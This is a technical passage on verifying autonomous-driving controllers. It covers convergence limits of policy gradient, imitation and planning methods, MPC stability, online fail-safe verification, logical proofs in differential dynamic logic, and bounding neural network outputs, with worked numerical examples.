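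When a policy uses the same weights for different states, the global convergence guarantee generally no longer holds. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) notes that there can be exponentially many local maxima, which are policies that no small change improves. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives guarantees for neural policies, but they depend on how well the network can represent good policies and how well exploration covers the relevant states.

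PPO adds a complication of its own. It collects a batch of driving and updates the policy several times on that batch, with a clipped objective that discourages large changes. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, treat this as gradient ascent with a growing bias. For C batches with K updates each and step size η, they prove in the exact-gradient case that

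smallest |∇J|² ≤ 2Δ/(ηCK) + η²(K − 1)(2K − 1)R²G²/6,

where Δ is the initial shortfall and R and G are constants of the problem. More batches reduce the first term. The second comes from reusing data and doesn't shrink with longer training, though it is zero when K = 1. Halving η cuts it to a quarter, but then the first term needs twice as many batches to reach the same level.

The left-hand side is the slope of the return, so the theorem shows that training comes close to a point where the return is flat, which could be the best policy, a mediocre local maximum or a plateau. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, with a critic that learns alongside the policy. The "closed loop" in the title is between the policy and the critic and doesn't include a vehicle. Under one schedule, their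 bounds fall as T^(−2/5) after T updates, so making them ten times smaller takes about 316 times as many updates. They assume that every relevant action keeps a minimum probability, and state that the guarantees don't cover unrestricted neural PPO.

Results for neural networks now exist, but only under demanding conditions. The value estimate in *Distributed Neural Policy Gradient Algorithm for Global Convergence* (2025) converges as both the network's width and the number of iterations go to infinity, if the true value function belongs to a suitable class. *Neural Actor-Critic Learning with Minimax Critics and Reflected Langevin Sampling* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the shortfall in return for networks of finite size, if the value functions are smooth and training can restart from states spread over the whole space.

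Their fastest rate also requires the value to have a single peak as the action varies. For six state variables, one action variable and a smoothness index of 3, the bound then falls roughly as n^(−2/13), where n is the number of samples per update. Halving the bound takes about 90 times as much data. With 480 state variables, it takes about 10⁷³ times as much. These are upper bounds, so actual training may do much better.

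The single-peak condition is also doubtful in driving. At the merge, the car can do well by arriving clearly before or after the van, but does badly if it arrives at the same time, so the value has two peaks. Huang and colleagues prove convergence for that case too, but the worst-case effort of sampling actions grows faster than any power of n.

### Imitation

An imitation learner's training loss can settle at a low value even if the policy drives badly. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε per step in situations from the expert's driving, and each bad step adds a penalty of at most 1. The first error occurs at step t with probability at most ε, and it can spoil that step and every later one in a drive of T steps. Summing over t gives an expected extra penalty of at most εT(T + 1)/2, which grows as T².

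In dataset aggregation (DAgger), the learner drives, an expert labels the situations it reaches with the right action, and training repeats on all the data collected so far. The error rate ε is therefore measured on situations that the learner itself brings about. If an expert could recover from any single error at a cost of at most u, the extra cost is about uεT.

| Drive, at 10 decisions a second | Plain cloning, ε = 0.001 | Dataset aggregation, ε = 0.001, u = 5 |
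|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds (T = 100) | at most 5 bad steps | about 0.5 |
| 100 seconds (T = 1,000) | at most 500 | about 5 |

The guarantee for dataset aggregation applies to the best policy produced during training, which may not be the last. It also relies on the car being able to recover from errors. If an error puts the car in a ditch, u grows with the time remaining and the advantage over plain cloning disappears. Plain cloning may do better than its worst-case bound, but the drop in PDM-Open's score from open to closed loop shows that the problem occurs in practice.

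### Planners and their deadlines

Convergence theorems for planners mostly describe what happens with unlimited time, while in the car a planner may have 50 milliseconds.

| Method | With unlimited time | When time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| A* search on a fixed graph | The cheapest path in the graph | Possibly no path |
| RRT* (random tree search) | A path whose cost approaches the optimum | The best path so far, if there is one |
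| Monte Carlo tree search | The best first action, according to the simulation | The action that looks best so far |
| Non-convex trajectory optimisation | Usually a local optimum | A trajectory that may still break constraints |
| Fixed candidates, as in PDM-Closed | The best of 15 | The same, if there is time to score all 15 |

A* expands the most promising partial path first, using an estimate of the remaining cost. If no step has a negative cost and the estimate is never too high, it finds the cheapest path or establishes that none exists. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) describes this kind of search as well developed and in commercial use for choosing routes. For trajectories, the weakness is that the graph can omit paths the car could drive. If a car has 30 cm of sideways room in a gap and the graph's points are 50 cm apart, the search may correctly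 report that the graph has no path through the gap, even though the car could fit.

RRT* grows a tree towards random points instead of searching a fixed graph, and reconnects branches whenever it finds a better route. As the number of samples grows, the probability that it finds a path approaches 1 if some path keeps a margin from every obstacle, and under further conditions the path's quality approaches the optimum. These limits may tell us little about the result after a fixed number of samples. If a merge requires a sample from a region that takes up 0.1% of the search space, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 random samples all miss it.

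Monte Carlo tree search simulates sequences of actions, trying the actions that have done well more often without abandoning the others. With finitely many actions and a fixed horizon, its choice converges to the best first action as the number of simulations grows. If one simulation takes 0.1 milliseconds, the search can run 500 in 50 milliseconds. Choosing among seven actions at each of four decisions gives 2,401 possible sequences, so most would go untried in that time.

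Trajectory optimisers improve a whole trajectory at each step and can be very fast near a solution, where a good method roughly squares a small error each time (0.01, 0.0001, 0.00000001). But the merge has two local optima, one ahead of the van and one behind it. A solver that starts from a 17 m/s plan may raise the speed to the 20 m/s limit and stop there, with the car 0.4 m in front of the van. It would have converged, although the 8 m/s plan is far better. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos, 2019) warns that settling for a local optimum may also compromise safety guarantees that assumed the global one.

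### Stability of model predictive control

Proving that the moving car settles is a separate problem, and the standard method for MPC uses a Lyapunov function. This function assigns each state a number that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and lower after every step. If one exists and meets some continuity conditions, the car approaches its target and stays near it. For MPC, the optimal cost J*(x) of the plan from state x can serve as this function.

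The planner looks only N steps ahead, so the designer adds a terminal condition. Every plan must end in a region around the target where a simple controller could take over, and a terminal cost must be large enough to cover that controller's remaining steps. After the car has carried out the first control u, it can construct a new plan without optimising anything. It keeps the rest of the old plan and adds one step of the simple controller. (Control engineers call the lasting existence of a valid plan recursive feasibility.) The patched plan costs at most the old total minus ℓ(x, u), the cost of the step just taken, and the new optimum can't cost more than the patched plan. Therefore

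J*(next x) ≤ J*(x) − ℓ(x, u).

For instance, let x be the error in a following gap, in metres. The controller chooses a correction u, the error becomes x + u, and the penalty for the step is x² + u². The best correction is −0.618x, which gives a total penalty of 1.618x² over this and all later steps. From an error of 5 m, the total is 40.5. The first step adds 34.5 and leaves an error of 1.9 m, from which the total is 5.9.

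The argument only requires that the new plan's cost function value be no higher than the patched plan's, so the solver doesn't have to find the best plan. It can start from the patched plan, improve it until the deadline and return the best valid plan it has found. With one more condition near the target, the car is stable even if the solver never converges.

The reverse also happens in Rosenfelder and colleagues' parking example, where the best plan is to stay put. The next step then begins in the same state with the same optimal cost, so the inequality fails. Their controller had no terminal condition, but stability doesn't always require one. Perez and colleagues' proof, for example, uses no terminal constraint.

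Discounting can also undermine stability, because it makes later errors count for less, so the optimal policy may leave a slowly growing error uncorrected. *Value iteration with stopping criterion* (2026) gives conditions under which value iteration can stop after finitely many sweeps with a stabilising and nearly optimal policy. One of its stopping tests requires the discount factor to exceed a threshold. A neural network policy comes with no optimal cost that could serve as a Lyapunov function, so researchers train a second network to be one.

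### Evidence from driving

The theory does not establish how far a typical trained policy ends up from the optimum. Makantasis and colleagues measured this on a simulated three-lane motorway by comparing a deep Q-network with dynamic programming. The network chose one of seven actions every second, and dynamic programming optimised the same objectives with the same actions over the full 60 seconds. The other cars kept a constant speed and stayed in their lanes to make this possible, but dynamic programming was still too slow for real-time use.

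| One vehicle enters every | Time at desired speed, dynamic programming | Time at desired speed, learned | Learned policy's collisions in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s | 85% | 73% | 0 |
| 4 s | 83% | 64% | 0 |
| 2 s (as in training) | 87% | 62% | 0 |
| 1 s | 72% | 56% | 2 |

The gap is widest, at 25 percentage points, at the traffic density used in training, so unfamiliar traffic can't explain it. Part of the gap may arise because dynamic programming had a perfect forecast of the other cars, whereas the network's input covered only 100 m ahead and 60 m behind. The comparison would be more direct if it included the total reward, which both methods were optimising.

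The two-collision difference between the last row and the others could be luck. A policy that crashes in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a crash and a 26% chance of crashing at least twice.

These tables also give one figure per condition, so they don't show how much a second training run would have differed. Training starts from random weights and explores at random, and *Reinforcement Learning* warns that results vary so much between runs that it is hard to draw valid conclusions. It relays a recommendation to report an interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results, with an estimate of its uncertainty.

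That statistic suits a comparison of algorithms better than a safety check. Suppose eight runs score 93, 92, 91, 90, 89, 88, 60 and 35. The ordinary mean is about 80, but the interquartile mean is 89.5 and doesn't show that two runs failed. A verifier needs to know about those two because they suggest that the next retraining could also fail. A small number of runs may also include no failures. If one run in five fails, three runs will all succeed about half the time.

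Good results across random seeds are evidence about the training method, but the car uses the weights from only one run, so that policy needs its own tests.

### What an engineer can check

Most of these guarantees depend on quantities that an engineer can't observe, such as the distance to the best policy, but some useful substitutes are measurable.

| Computation | Check | What a good result supports |
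|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | Largest change δ in the last sweep | The policy is within 2γδ/(1 − γ) of the best, for that model |
| Q-learning | Largest estimate against the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ | The estimates are at least possible |
| Policy gradient | Size of the gradient, critic error, and return over several seeds | Training has reached a flat spot, and does so repeatedly |
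| Imitation | Error rate in situations that the policy itself reaches | Small errors don't build up in those drives |
| Trajectory optimiser | Constraint violations, and results from other starting plans | The plan is valid and not obviously a poor local optimum |
| MPC | Whether the optimal cost falls by at least ℓ at each step | The car behaved as the stability proof predicts on that drive |

The Q-learning check takes little computation and would have caught the 61% of plain Q-learning runs on Atari in which the estimates reached impossible values. For Makantasis and colleagues' discount of 0.995, the limit is 200 times the largest reward or penalty, though estimates within that limit can still be wrong.

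The MPC check can reveal a bad model. If the recorded cost rises when it should fall according to the proof, the car or its surroundings didn't behave as modelled, or the solver returned a plan worse than the patched one.

None of the training checks limits what the policy does in rare states, because training optimises an average. Huang and colleagues state that the difference in return between two policies equals the difference in value between their choices in each state, weighted by how often the car is in that state, and divided by 1 − γ. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a state accounts for one millionth of the car's discounted time. If the worst action there yields a return 1,000 lower than the best, choosing it lowers the expected return by only 0.1, which nobody would notice on a training curve that fluctuates by several points.

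Raising the penalty for a crash doesn't solve the problem. If one drive in a million ends in a crash, the penalty must be a million to average 1 per drive. The standard deviation per drive is 1,000, so even after a million simulated drives, the estimated average has a standard error of 1, as large as the average itself.

Makantasis and colleagues accept that training will miss some rare events. Their trained policy crashed in 2 to 4 of every 100 runs in a more realistic traffic simulator. After they added hand-written safety rules, it had no crashes in the same tests.

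Bouton and colleagues deal with the problem at the left turn by restricting training to actions that meet the specification with a high enough probability. The car therefore avoids a region of states during training, and they point out that its learned values there are inaccurate. If the car enters a state where no action meets the threshold, it ignores the learned values and follows the policy from value iteration, which covers every state in its table. The probabilities from value iteration hold on the road only if the model used to compute them is conservative about what the other car and the pedestrian might do.

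## Proving the limits of a planned policy

A planned policy computes its trajectory from an explicit model, so an engineer can require every trajectory to meet a condition before the car follows it. Most safety proofs for planners use the same condition, that the car adopts a plan only if a safe continuation exists from the plan's end. In model predictive control (MPC) the condition leads to recursive feasibility, in online verification the continuation is a fail-safe trajectory, and in a logical proof the condition becomes an invariant.

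### Why a collision-free plan is not enough

Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 40 m to stop. Its planner looks one second ahead. When the wall is 35 m away, the planner accepts a plan to hold this speed because the car would travel only 20 m in that second, but a crash is already unavoidable. *Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving using an Adversarial Road Model* (2020) describes the general problem. Each plan satisfies the constraints up to its own horizon, but after carrying out the first part, the car has to solve a new problem from its new state, and that problem may have no solution.

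MPC can prevent this with the terminal condition from its stability proof, which requires plans to end in a region called the terminal set. Here, that set has to be safe but needn't surround the target. *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments* (2023) requires that, from any state in the set, some control keeps the car inside the set and within its safety constraints. A car that has stopped in a suitable place meets this requirement because it can stay there. Recursive feasibility then follows by induction, using the patched plan from the stability proof, which consists of the rest of the old plan plus a control that keeps the car in the set.

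If the terminal set in the wall example contains only standstill, the planner must look at least four seconds ahead, because the car takes that long to stop from 20 m/s. A larger set could include every state in which the distance to the wall is at least the braking distance, v²/10. A one-second horizon would then be enough, and the car would start braking 40 m from the wall. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) also favours large terminal sets, but notes that when the sets change over time, it isn't enough for each one to be safe by itself. For example, if a plan ends in a lay-by that the map shows as empty, and the sensors then detect a parked lorry there, the rest of the plan is no longer valid. Successive terminal sets must therefore be compatible, and the prediction model must match the real car and its sensors.

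A car can have a valid plan at every step and still make no progress. *Safe Trajectory Tracking in Uncertain Environments* (2020) proves recursive feasibility among road users whose movements are uncertain, but leaves closed-loop stability for future research.

### Checking each plan while driving

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, turn the idea into a check that works with any planner. In each planning cycle, the system does the following:

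1. It predicts every place that each other road user could lawfully occupy at each future moment.
2. It compares the planner's intended trajectory with these predictions and finds the last point at which the car could still avoid a collision.
3. From that point it computes a fail-safe trajectory, which brakes if that is enough and otherwise swerves, and which ends in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely.
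4. If this succeeds, the car may drive the intended trajectory up to that point, with the fail-safe trajectory attached. If not, the car continues with the last plan that passed.

The first step is set-based prediction. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes it as computing everything another car could physically reach, then removing whatever would break a traffic rule. For example, if a car ahead is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s², the prediction first includes all motion within those limits, then excludes any motion above the speed limit of 14 m/s.

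| Time from now | Least distance travelled | Greatest distance travelled | Uncertainty in position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 6.0 m | 11.5 m | 5.5 m |
| 2 s | 6.3 m | 25.3 m | 19.1 m |
| 3 s | 6.3 m | 39.3 m | 33.1 m |

The least distance stops growing because the car has halted and may not reverse. The uncertainty grows quickly, so rejecting every trajectory that touches these sets would rule out a great many. Pek and Althoff avoid this by accepting the first part of a trajectory if a fail-safe trajectory can follow it.

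Computing every state from which the car could stay safe indefinitely would take too long in traffic. Pek and Althoff therefore use a smaller set of safe end states, in which the car is far enough from the vehicle ahead either to brake behind it or to swerve into the next lane. They also deliberately overestimate the space that other road users could occupy. Both approximations can only make the car more cautious.

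The proof that the car remains safe is again an induction. The car starts at a standstill, where its fallback is to stay put. In each later cycle, it either adopts a new plan with a fail-safe trajectory attached or continues with the old one. The old plan remains valid because its check already covered everything other road users might lawfully do in the meantime. *SanDRA* (Lin et al.) uses the same scheme for its fail-safe plans.

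For example, a car's sensors show 30 m of clear road, its brakes act after 0.3 s, and it then slows at 5 m/s². It needs 0.3v + v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v m/s.

| Proposed speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total | Verdict with 30 m clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 4.5 m | 22.5 m | 27.0 m | Pass |
| 16 m/s | 4.8 m | 25.6 m | 30.4 m | Fail |

With 30 m of clear road, the highest speed that passes verification is about 15.9 m/s. If the car is driving at 15 m/s and the planner proposes 16 m/s, the proposal fails and the car keeps its last verified plan, which includes a stop. If the sensors show 33 m of clear road in the next cycle, the 16 m/s proposal passes.

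A gentler stop is more comfortable but takes longer, and the sets for other road users keep growing during it. Stopping from 15 m/s takes 3 s at 5 m/s² and 7.5 s at 2 m/s². *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) notes that very comfortable fail-safe stops can make the car drive too cautiously overall, and uses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

### Traffic that the car cannot see

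The clear distance also depends on what the car can't see. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) cites three collisions in 2023 and 2024 in which a bus, a truck or an SUV had hidden the other road user from a driverless Waymo car. The paper's planner assumes that every hidden stretch of road may contain a vehicle, and predicts that vehicle's possible positions as it would for a visible one.

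In simulation, a car with a target speed of 15 m/s approached a crest that reduced its view from 50 m to 15 m. A planner that ignored hidden traffic kept close to the target speed and couldn't stop for a stationary vehicle behind the crest. With a safety check added, the same planner stopped the car in time, but it also braked hard when the road was empty, then accelerated rapidly until the check intervened again.

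The third version built the check into the planning. It kept a candidate trajectory only if the trajectory suited the most likely course of events and left a safe fallback for every other. This car slowed down before the crest and never needed emergency braking. It still had to drive more slowly, because with 15 m of visible road, braking at 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 s, the stopping formula allows at most about 11.3 m/s.

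### Proving a rule once for all situations

A logical proof can cover every situation of a given kind in advance, whereas online verification checks each situation as it arises. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) uses differential dynamic logic (dL) for such a proof. This is a logic for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. Its central expression, [α]φ, means that φ is true after every possible run of program α.

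They introduce it with a toy car. The car is at distance p from a wall, and its controller sets the velocity v directly, with negative values meaning towards the wall. The controller acts at least once every T seconds and may choose any v for which

p + Tv > 0.

This rule is a control envelope. It leaves the choice of velocity open, so a proof about the envelope covers every controller that stays within it. The claim to prove is

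T > 0 and p > 0 → [(choose v within the envelope; move for at most T seconds)*] p > 0.

The asterisk means that the car may repeat the two steps any number of times.

The proof uses p > 0 as its invariant, a property that each repetition preserves. After t seconds, where t is between 0 and T, the car is at p + tv, which equals

(1 − t/T) · p + (t/T) · (p + Tv).

This is a weighted average of p, which is positive at the start of the step, and p + Tv, which is positive by the rule, so it is positive too. The car therefore doesn't reach the wall during the step. The next step starts with p > 0 again, so the result holds however long the car drives.

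With p = 3 m and T = 0.5 s, the rule requires v > −6 m/s. If the controller chooses −5 m/s, the car is 0.5 m from the wall after half a second, and the next velocity must be above −1 m/s. The car can keep approaching in ever smaller steps without touching the wall. But if the controller takes 0.7 s to act again, a car moving at −5 m/s hits the wall after 0.6 s. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply here because its assumption about T was false.

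Real cars can't change speed instantly. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, give an envelope for a car that either accelerates at A or brakes at B, while a disturbance such as a slope changes its acceleration by up to d. The car may accelerate only if it could do so for T seconds and still stop before the obstacle. The distance to the obstacle must therefore exceed

vT + ½(A + d)T² + (v + (A + d)T)² / (2(B − d)).

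At v = 10 m/s, with T = 0.5 s, A = 2, B = 5 and d = 0.5 m/s², this comes to 19.4 m. Braking alone takes 11.1 m. The car must brake at any distance between the two. The invariant is that the car always has more than its braking distance left, as in the larger terminal set for the wall example.

Prebet and colleagues' full model has two cars in one lane. The controlled car's reaction time and braking strength can vary within fixed limits, and the other car can change its acceleration at any moment within its own limits. The researchers used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the cars never collide unless they start in a state where a crash is unavoidable. The limits are symbols in the proof instead of numbers, so an engineer can insert a lower braking value for a wet road without proving the theorem again.

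Such proofs take skilled work. Fulton and Platzer point out that the general problem is undecidable. No algorithm can settle every claim of this form, so people have to guide the prover. Prebet and colleagues' theorem covers only a single straight lane. Online verification can handle a much wider range of traffic because it checks only the current situation.

### Tests on the road and on recorded traffic

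*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated online verification in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. Pek and Althoff later carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series, and the car remained safe in all of them. In one, they used a deliberately bad planner that chose random target speeds and made the car weave from side to side. The planner accelerated the car to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy vehicle, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped the car directly in front of it. In another, the car swerved around a simulated vehicle that had cut in and braked, and in a third it swerved around a foam pedestrian. Verification took between 13 and 26 milliseconds in these three experiments.

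The traffic in these experiments was simple, so Pek and Althoff also recorded a human driver on a 17 km route near Munich and checked the recordings afterwards. Of the four drives, they report results from the one with the most interventions. The system verified 6,056 of 6,157 situations (98.4%), and they examined the other 101 by hand. Prediction and fail-safe planning together took about 36 milliseconds on average.

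| Why verification failed | Cases | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Large uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly in the lane | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | No |
| Solver found no trajectory although one existed | 14 | No |
| Another vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | No |

The drives lasted 23 minutes on average, so the 101 failures correspond to roughly 23 seconds of driving. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. These figures suggest that the check would seldom interfere with the driving, but they don't measure safety. The software never controlled the car on this route, and it might intervene more or less often with an automated planner.

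Adding right-of-way rules would remove the largest group of false alarms. The car could then assume, for instance, that an oncoming driver won't turn across its path. But the guarantee would also depend on that driver giving way.

In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) tested the method in critical urban scenarios recorded in real traffic. Even with a planner that was unaware of other road users, the car executed only safe trajectories. They call this "legal safety": the car causes no accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. Because the check makes no assumptions about how the planner works, it can also be used with a neural network planner.

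### Faster computation

Checks take longer when more road users are nearby. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff start with a coarse model that gives a quick, cautious answer, then refine it if time remains. Stopping early is safe because the coarse model can reject a safe plan but can't accept an unsafe one.

*Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) speeds up Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, which works backwards from a collision to find every state from which the worst possible disturbance could force one, whatever the controller does. Engineers have usually computed this set in advance, which can take hours, with the vehicle looking up the results as it drives. Weekly and Bayen recompute it on a workstation graphics processor 112 times a second for a pursuit problem with three state variables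 and 61 times a second for one with four.

These are standard test problems, and traffic has more variables. The four-variable grid has 31 points in each direction, or about 920,000 points. At the same resolution, six variables would need about 890 million. The method's result is also an approximation that approaches the exact answer as the grid gets finer, so a strict guarantee would need an extra margin for the error.

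In *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, Fan, He and colleagues (2025) replace the calculation with a neural network trained on the output of a conventional tool. In a test with one car and six state variables, this cut the time for each prediction step from 10.3 s to 0.1 s. A five-step check would still take about half a second, many times longer than Pek and Althoff's method, which uses a simpler vehicle model.

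Using the network also loses the conventional tool's guarantee. The network's predicted positions covered 98.6% of the conventional tool's set after one step and 95.1% after five, so the car could be outside the predicted positions. In 100 random tests with one car and 100 with two, the network's verdicts always matched the conventional tool's. If the tests are representative, the disagreement rate for each type could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

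### What the proofs leave out

All of these methods rely on the car perceiving its surroundings correctly. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the field of view, and Nyberg and colleagues assume perfect perception of everything in sight. In the stopping example, if the sensors show 30 m of clear road but only 25 m is clear, a car travelling at 15 m/s passes the check and hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. Nyberg and colleagues suggest treating the edge of the visible area as hidden, which would compensate for small errors but not for a failure to detect an object in plain view.

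The vehicle model is least reliable near the limit of the tyres' grip, where an emergency manoeuvre may take the car. Tyres share their grip between braking and turning. If the total is 8 m/s², swerving at 4.8 m/s² leaves 6.4 m/s² for braking, but if a wet road reduces the total to 5 m/s², only 1.4 m/s² remains. Pek and Althoff's planner allowed sideways accelerations of up to 8 m/s², but the highest they measured in any experiment was 4.8 m/s², so their tests provide no evidence about accelerations above that. They mention that enlarging the obstacles could allow for errors in following the planned path, but don't pursue this.

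The software may also differ from the mathematics. The 14 solver failures in the recorded drive, which Pek and Althoff attribute to numerical problems, were harmless because the car would have kept its previous plan, but an error that made an unsafe plan appear valid would be dangerous. Prebet and colleagues describe a tool chain, VeriPhy, that generates monitoring code from a dL proof and verifies the computer's rounded arithmetic.

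The case study's simulator had a more basic mismatch with the written specification. In the specification, the "brake" action always slows a moving car. In the simulator, it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would accelerate to 15 m/s when told to brake. The proof applied to the specification, which the simulator's default settings didn't follow.

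Other drivers can also violate the assumptions while driving legally. Pek and Althoff's experiments limited other vehicles to 5 m/s², whereas Nyberg and colleagues allow for braking at 8 m/s². As in the RSS example, a gap that is safe under the lower limit can be too short if the car ahead brakes harder.

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the fail-safe manoeuvre may itself provoke a collision if other road users break the rules. When the car stays in its lane, Pek and Althoff's planner ignores the vehicles behind it, because the law requires them to keep a safe distance. A verified emergency stop in front of a tailgater can therefore lead to a rear-end crash, for which the tailgater would be legally responsible.

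## Bounding what a neural network can output

A learned policy has no explicit plan to check, but its weights are fixed after training, and it computes its output from its input by a known series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions. The basic verification query is therefore a question about arithmetic: does the network f map every input in a set X to an output in a set Y of acceptable outputs?

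For Yan and Liu's merging network, X could contain every input with a gap of 5 to 10 m to the vehicle ahead and a closing speed of at least 2 m/s, and Y every acceleration of zero or less. If an input in X produces an output outside Y, the verifier should supply a counterexample, such as a gap of 7.3 m at which the car speeds up. Landers and Doryab describe two other kinds of result: the set of all outputs the network can produce from X, and the smallest change to an input that leads to a bad output.

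### Two neurons by hand

Many networks consist largely of ReLU neurons. ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A very small network has one input and two such neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

This is the absolute value of x, so the true range of y is 0 to 1. A verifier has to find that range from the weights.

The method that requires the least computation is interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper bound through each step. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so each neuron's output lies in [0, 1] and the sum in [0, 2]. The sum cannot exceed 1, because the first neuron is positive only when x is positive and the second only when x is negative. Interval arithmetic misses this limit because it treats the two neurons as independent.

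Linear relaxation expresses each neuron's bounds as linear functions of x. If a neuron's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line that joins 0 at z = l to u at z = u. Here the two lines are (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds them, x cancels, giving y ≤ 1, the tightest possible upper bound.

The lower bound uses the fact that ReLU(z) ≥ αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. If both neurons use the same slope, x cancels again and y ≥ 0. With a slope of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, the bound is only y ≥ x, which allows y = −1. Both choices are valid, so a good verifier searches for slopes that give a tight bound.

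Splitting the input at zero makes even interval arithmetic exact. For x in [−1, 0], the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs a value in [0, 1]. For x in [0, 1], the first outputs a value in [0, 1] and the second outputs 0. The sum lies in [0, 1] in both cases.

Bound propagation applies interval arithmetic or linear relaxation to a network layer by layer. It is sound because the computed range contains every possible output, but incomplete because that range may be too wide to answer the query.

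Branch and bound adds the splitting. Consider

y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5), again with x between −1 and 1.

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Suppose the query is whether y always stays below 0.6. The best bound from linear relaxation is 0.75, which leaves the question open. The verifier then splits at x = 0. In the left half both neurons output 0. In the right half the first neuron equals x, and a slope of ½ for the second gives

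y ≤ x − 2 · ½ · (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

The verifier proves the property for both halves, so the property holds. If one half had remained undecided, the verifier would have split it again. It stops when it has proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time. A split can divide an input range, as here, or fix whether one neuron is on or off. A ReLU network has finitely many neurons, so with exact arithmetic and enough time, splitting on neurons always either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

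### Why exact verification can take so long

A neuron is unstable if its input can be either positive or negative somewhere in X. Only unstable neurons need splitting, since a stable one is either always off or always passes its input on. If x in the first network ranged only from 0.2 to 0.4, both neurons would be stable and interval arithmetic would give the exact answer without splitting. With k unstable neurons, there can be up to 2^k combinations of on and off, which is more than a billion when k is 30.

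That count doesn't by itself rule out a shortcut. The stronger argument is that ReLU networks can encode logic problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. One of these is 3-SAT, where the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause in a list true. A typical clause is "a or b or not c".

The encoding uses 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause above is false and 0 if it is true. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of all such neurons, one for each clause, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. A second output, y₂, detects these by summing x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables, since each term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 is a solution to the puzzle, so a verifier that quickly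 decided every query about ReLU networks would quickly solve 3-SAT.

A proposed violation is easy to check. Once we know which neurons are on and which are off, the network is linear, and linear programming can quickly determine whether any input that produces those states is a counterexample. Searching for a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete, meaning that it is at least as hard as 3-SAT but its solutions can be checked quickly.

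This is the worst case, and tools often do much better. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools decided all 100 networks encoding random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. The organisers run each tool on rented machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each query. A tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict, loses 150 for a wrong one, and scores zero if it gives no verdict. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 queries in 24 benchmarks.

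| Tool | Place | Queries decided correctly |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 (94%) |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 3,108 (92%) |
| PyRAT | 3 | 2,679 (79%) |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2,637 (78%) |

α,β-CROWN had also won the year before, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and the α in its name refers to the adjustable slopes. Vibecheck was new. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it uses a similar combination of methods.

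SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, gives an idea of how much the splitting contributes. It searches for a counterexample, tries linear relaxation and then stops. On a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions (ACAS Xu), it proved 54 properties, while the leading tools proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. When researchers first studied these queries, some took days and some never finished. Three tools now decide all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per query.

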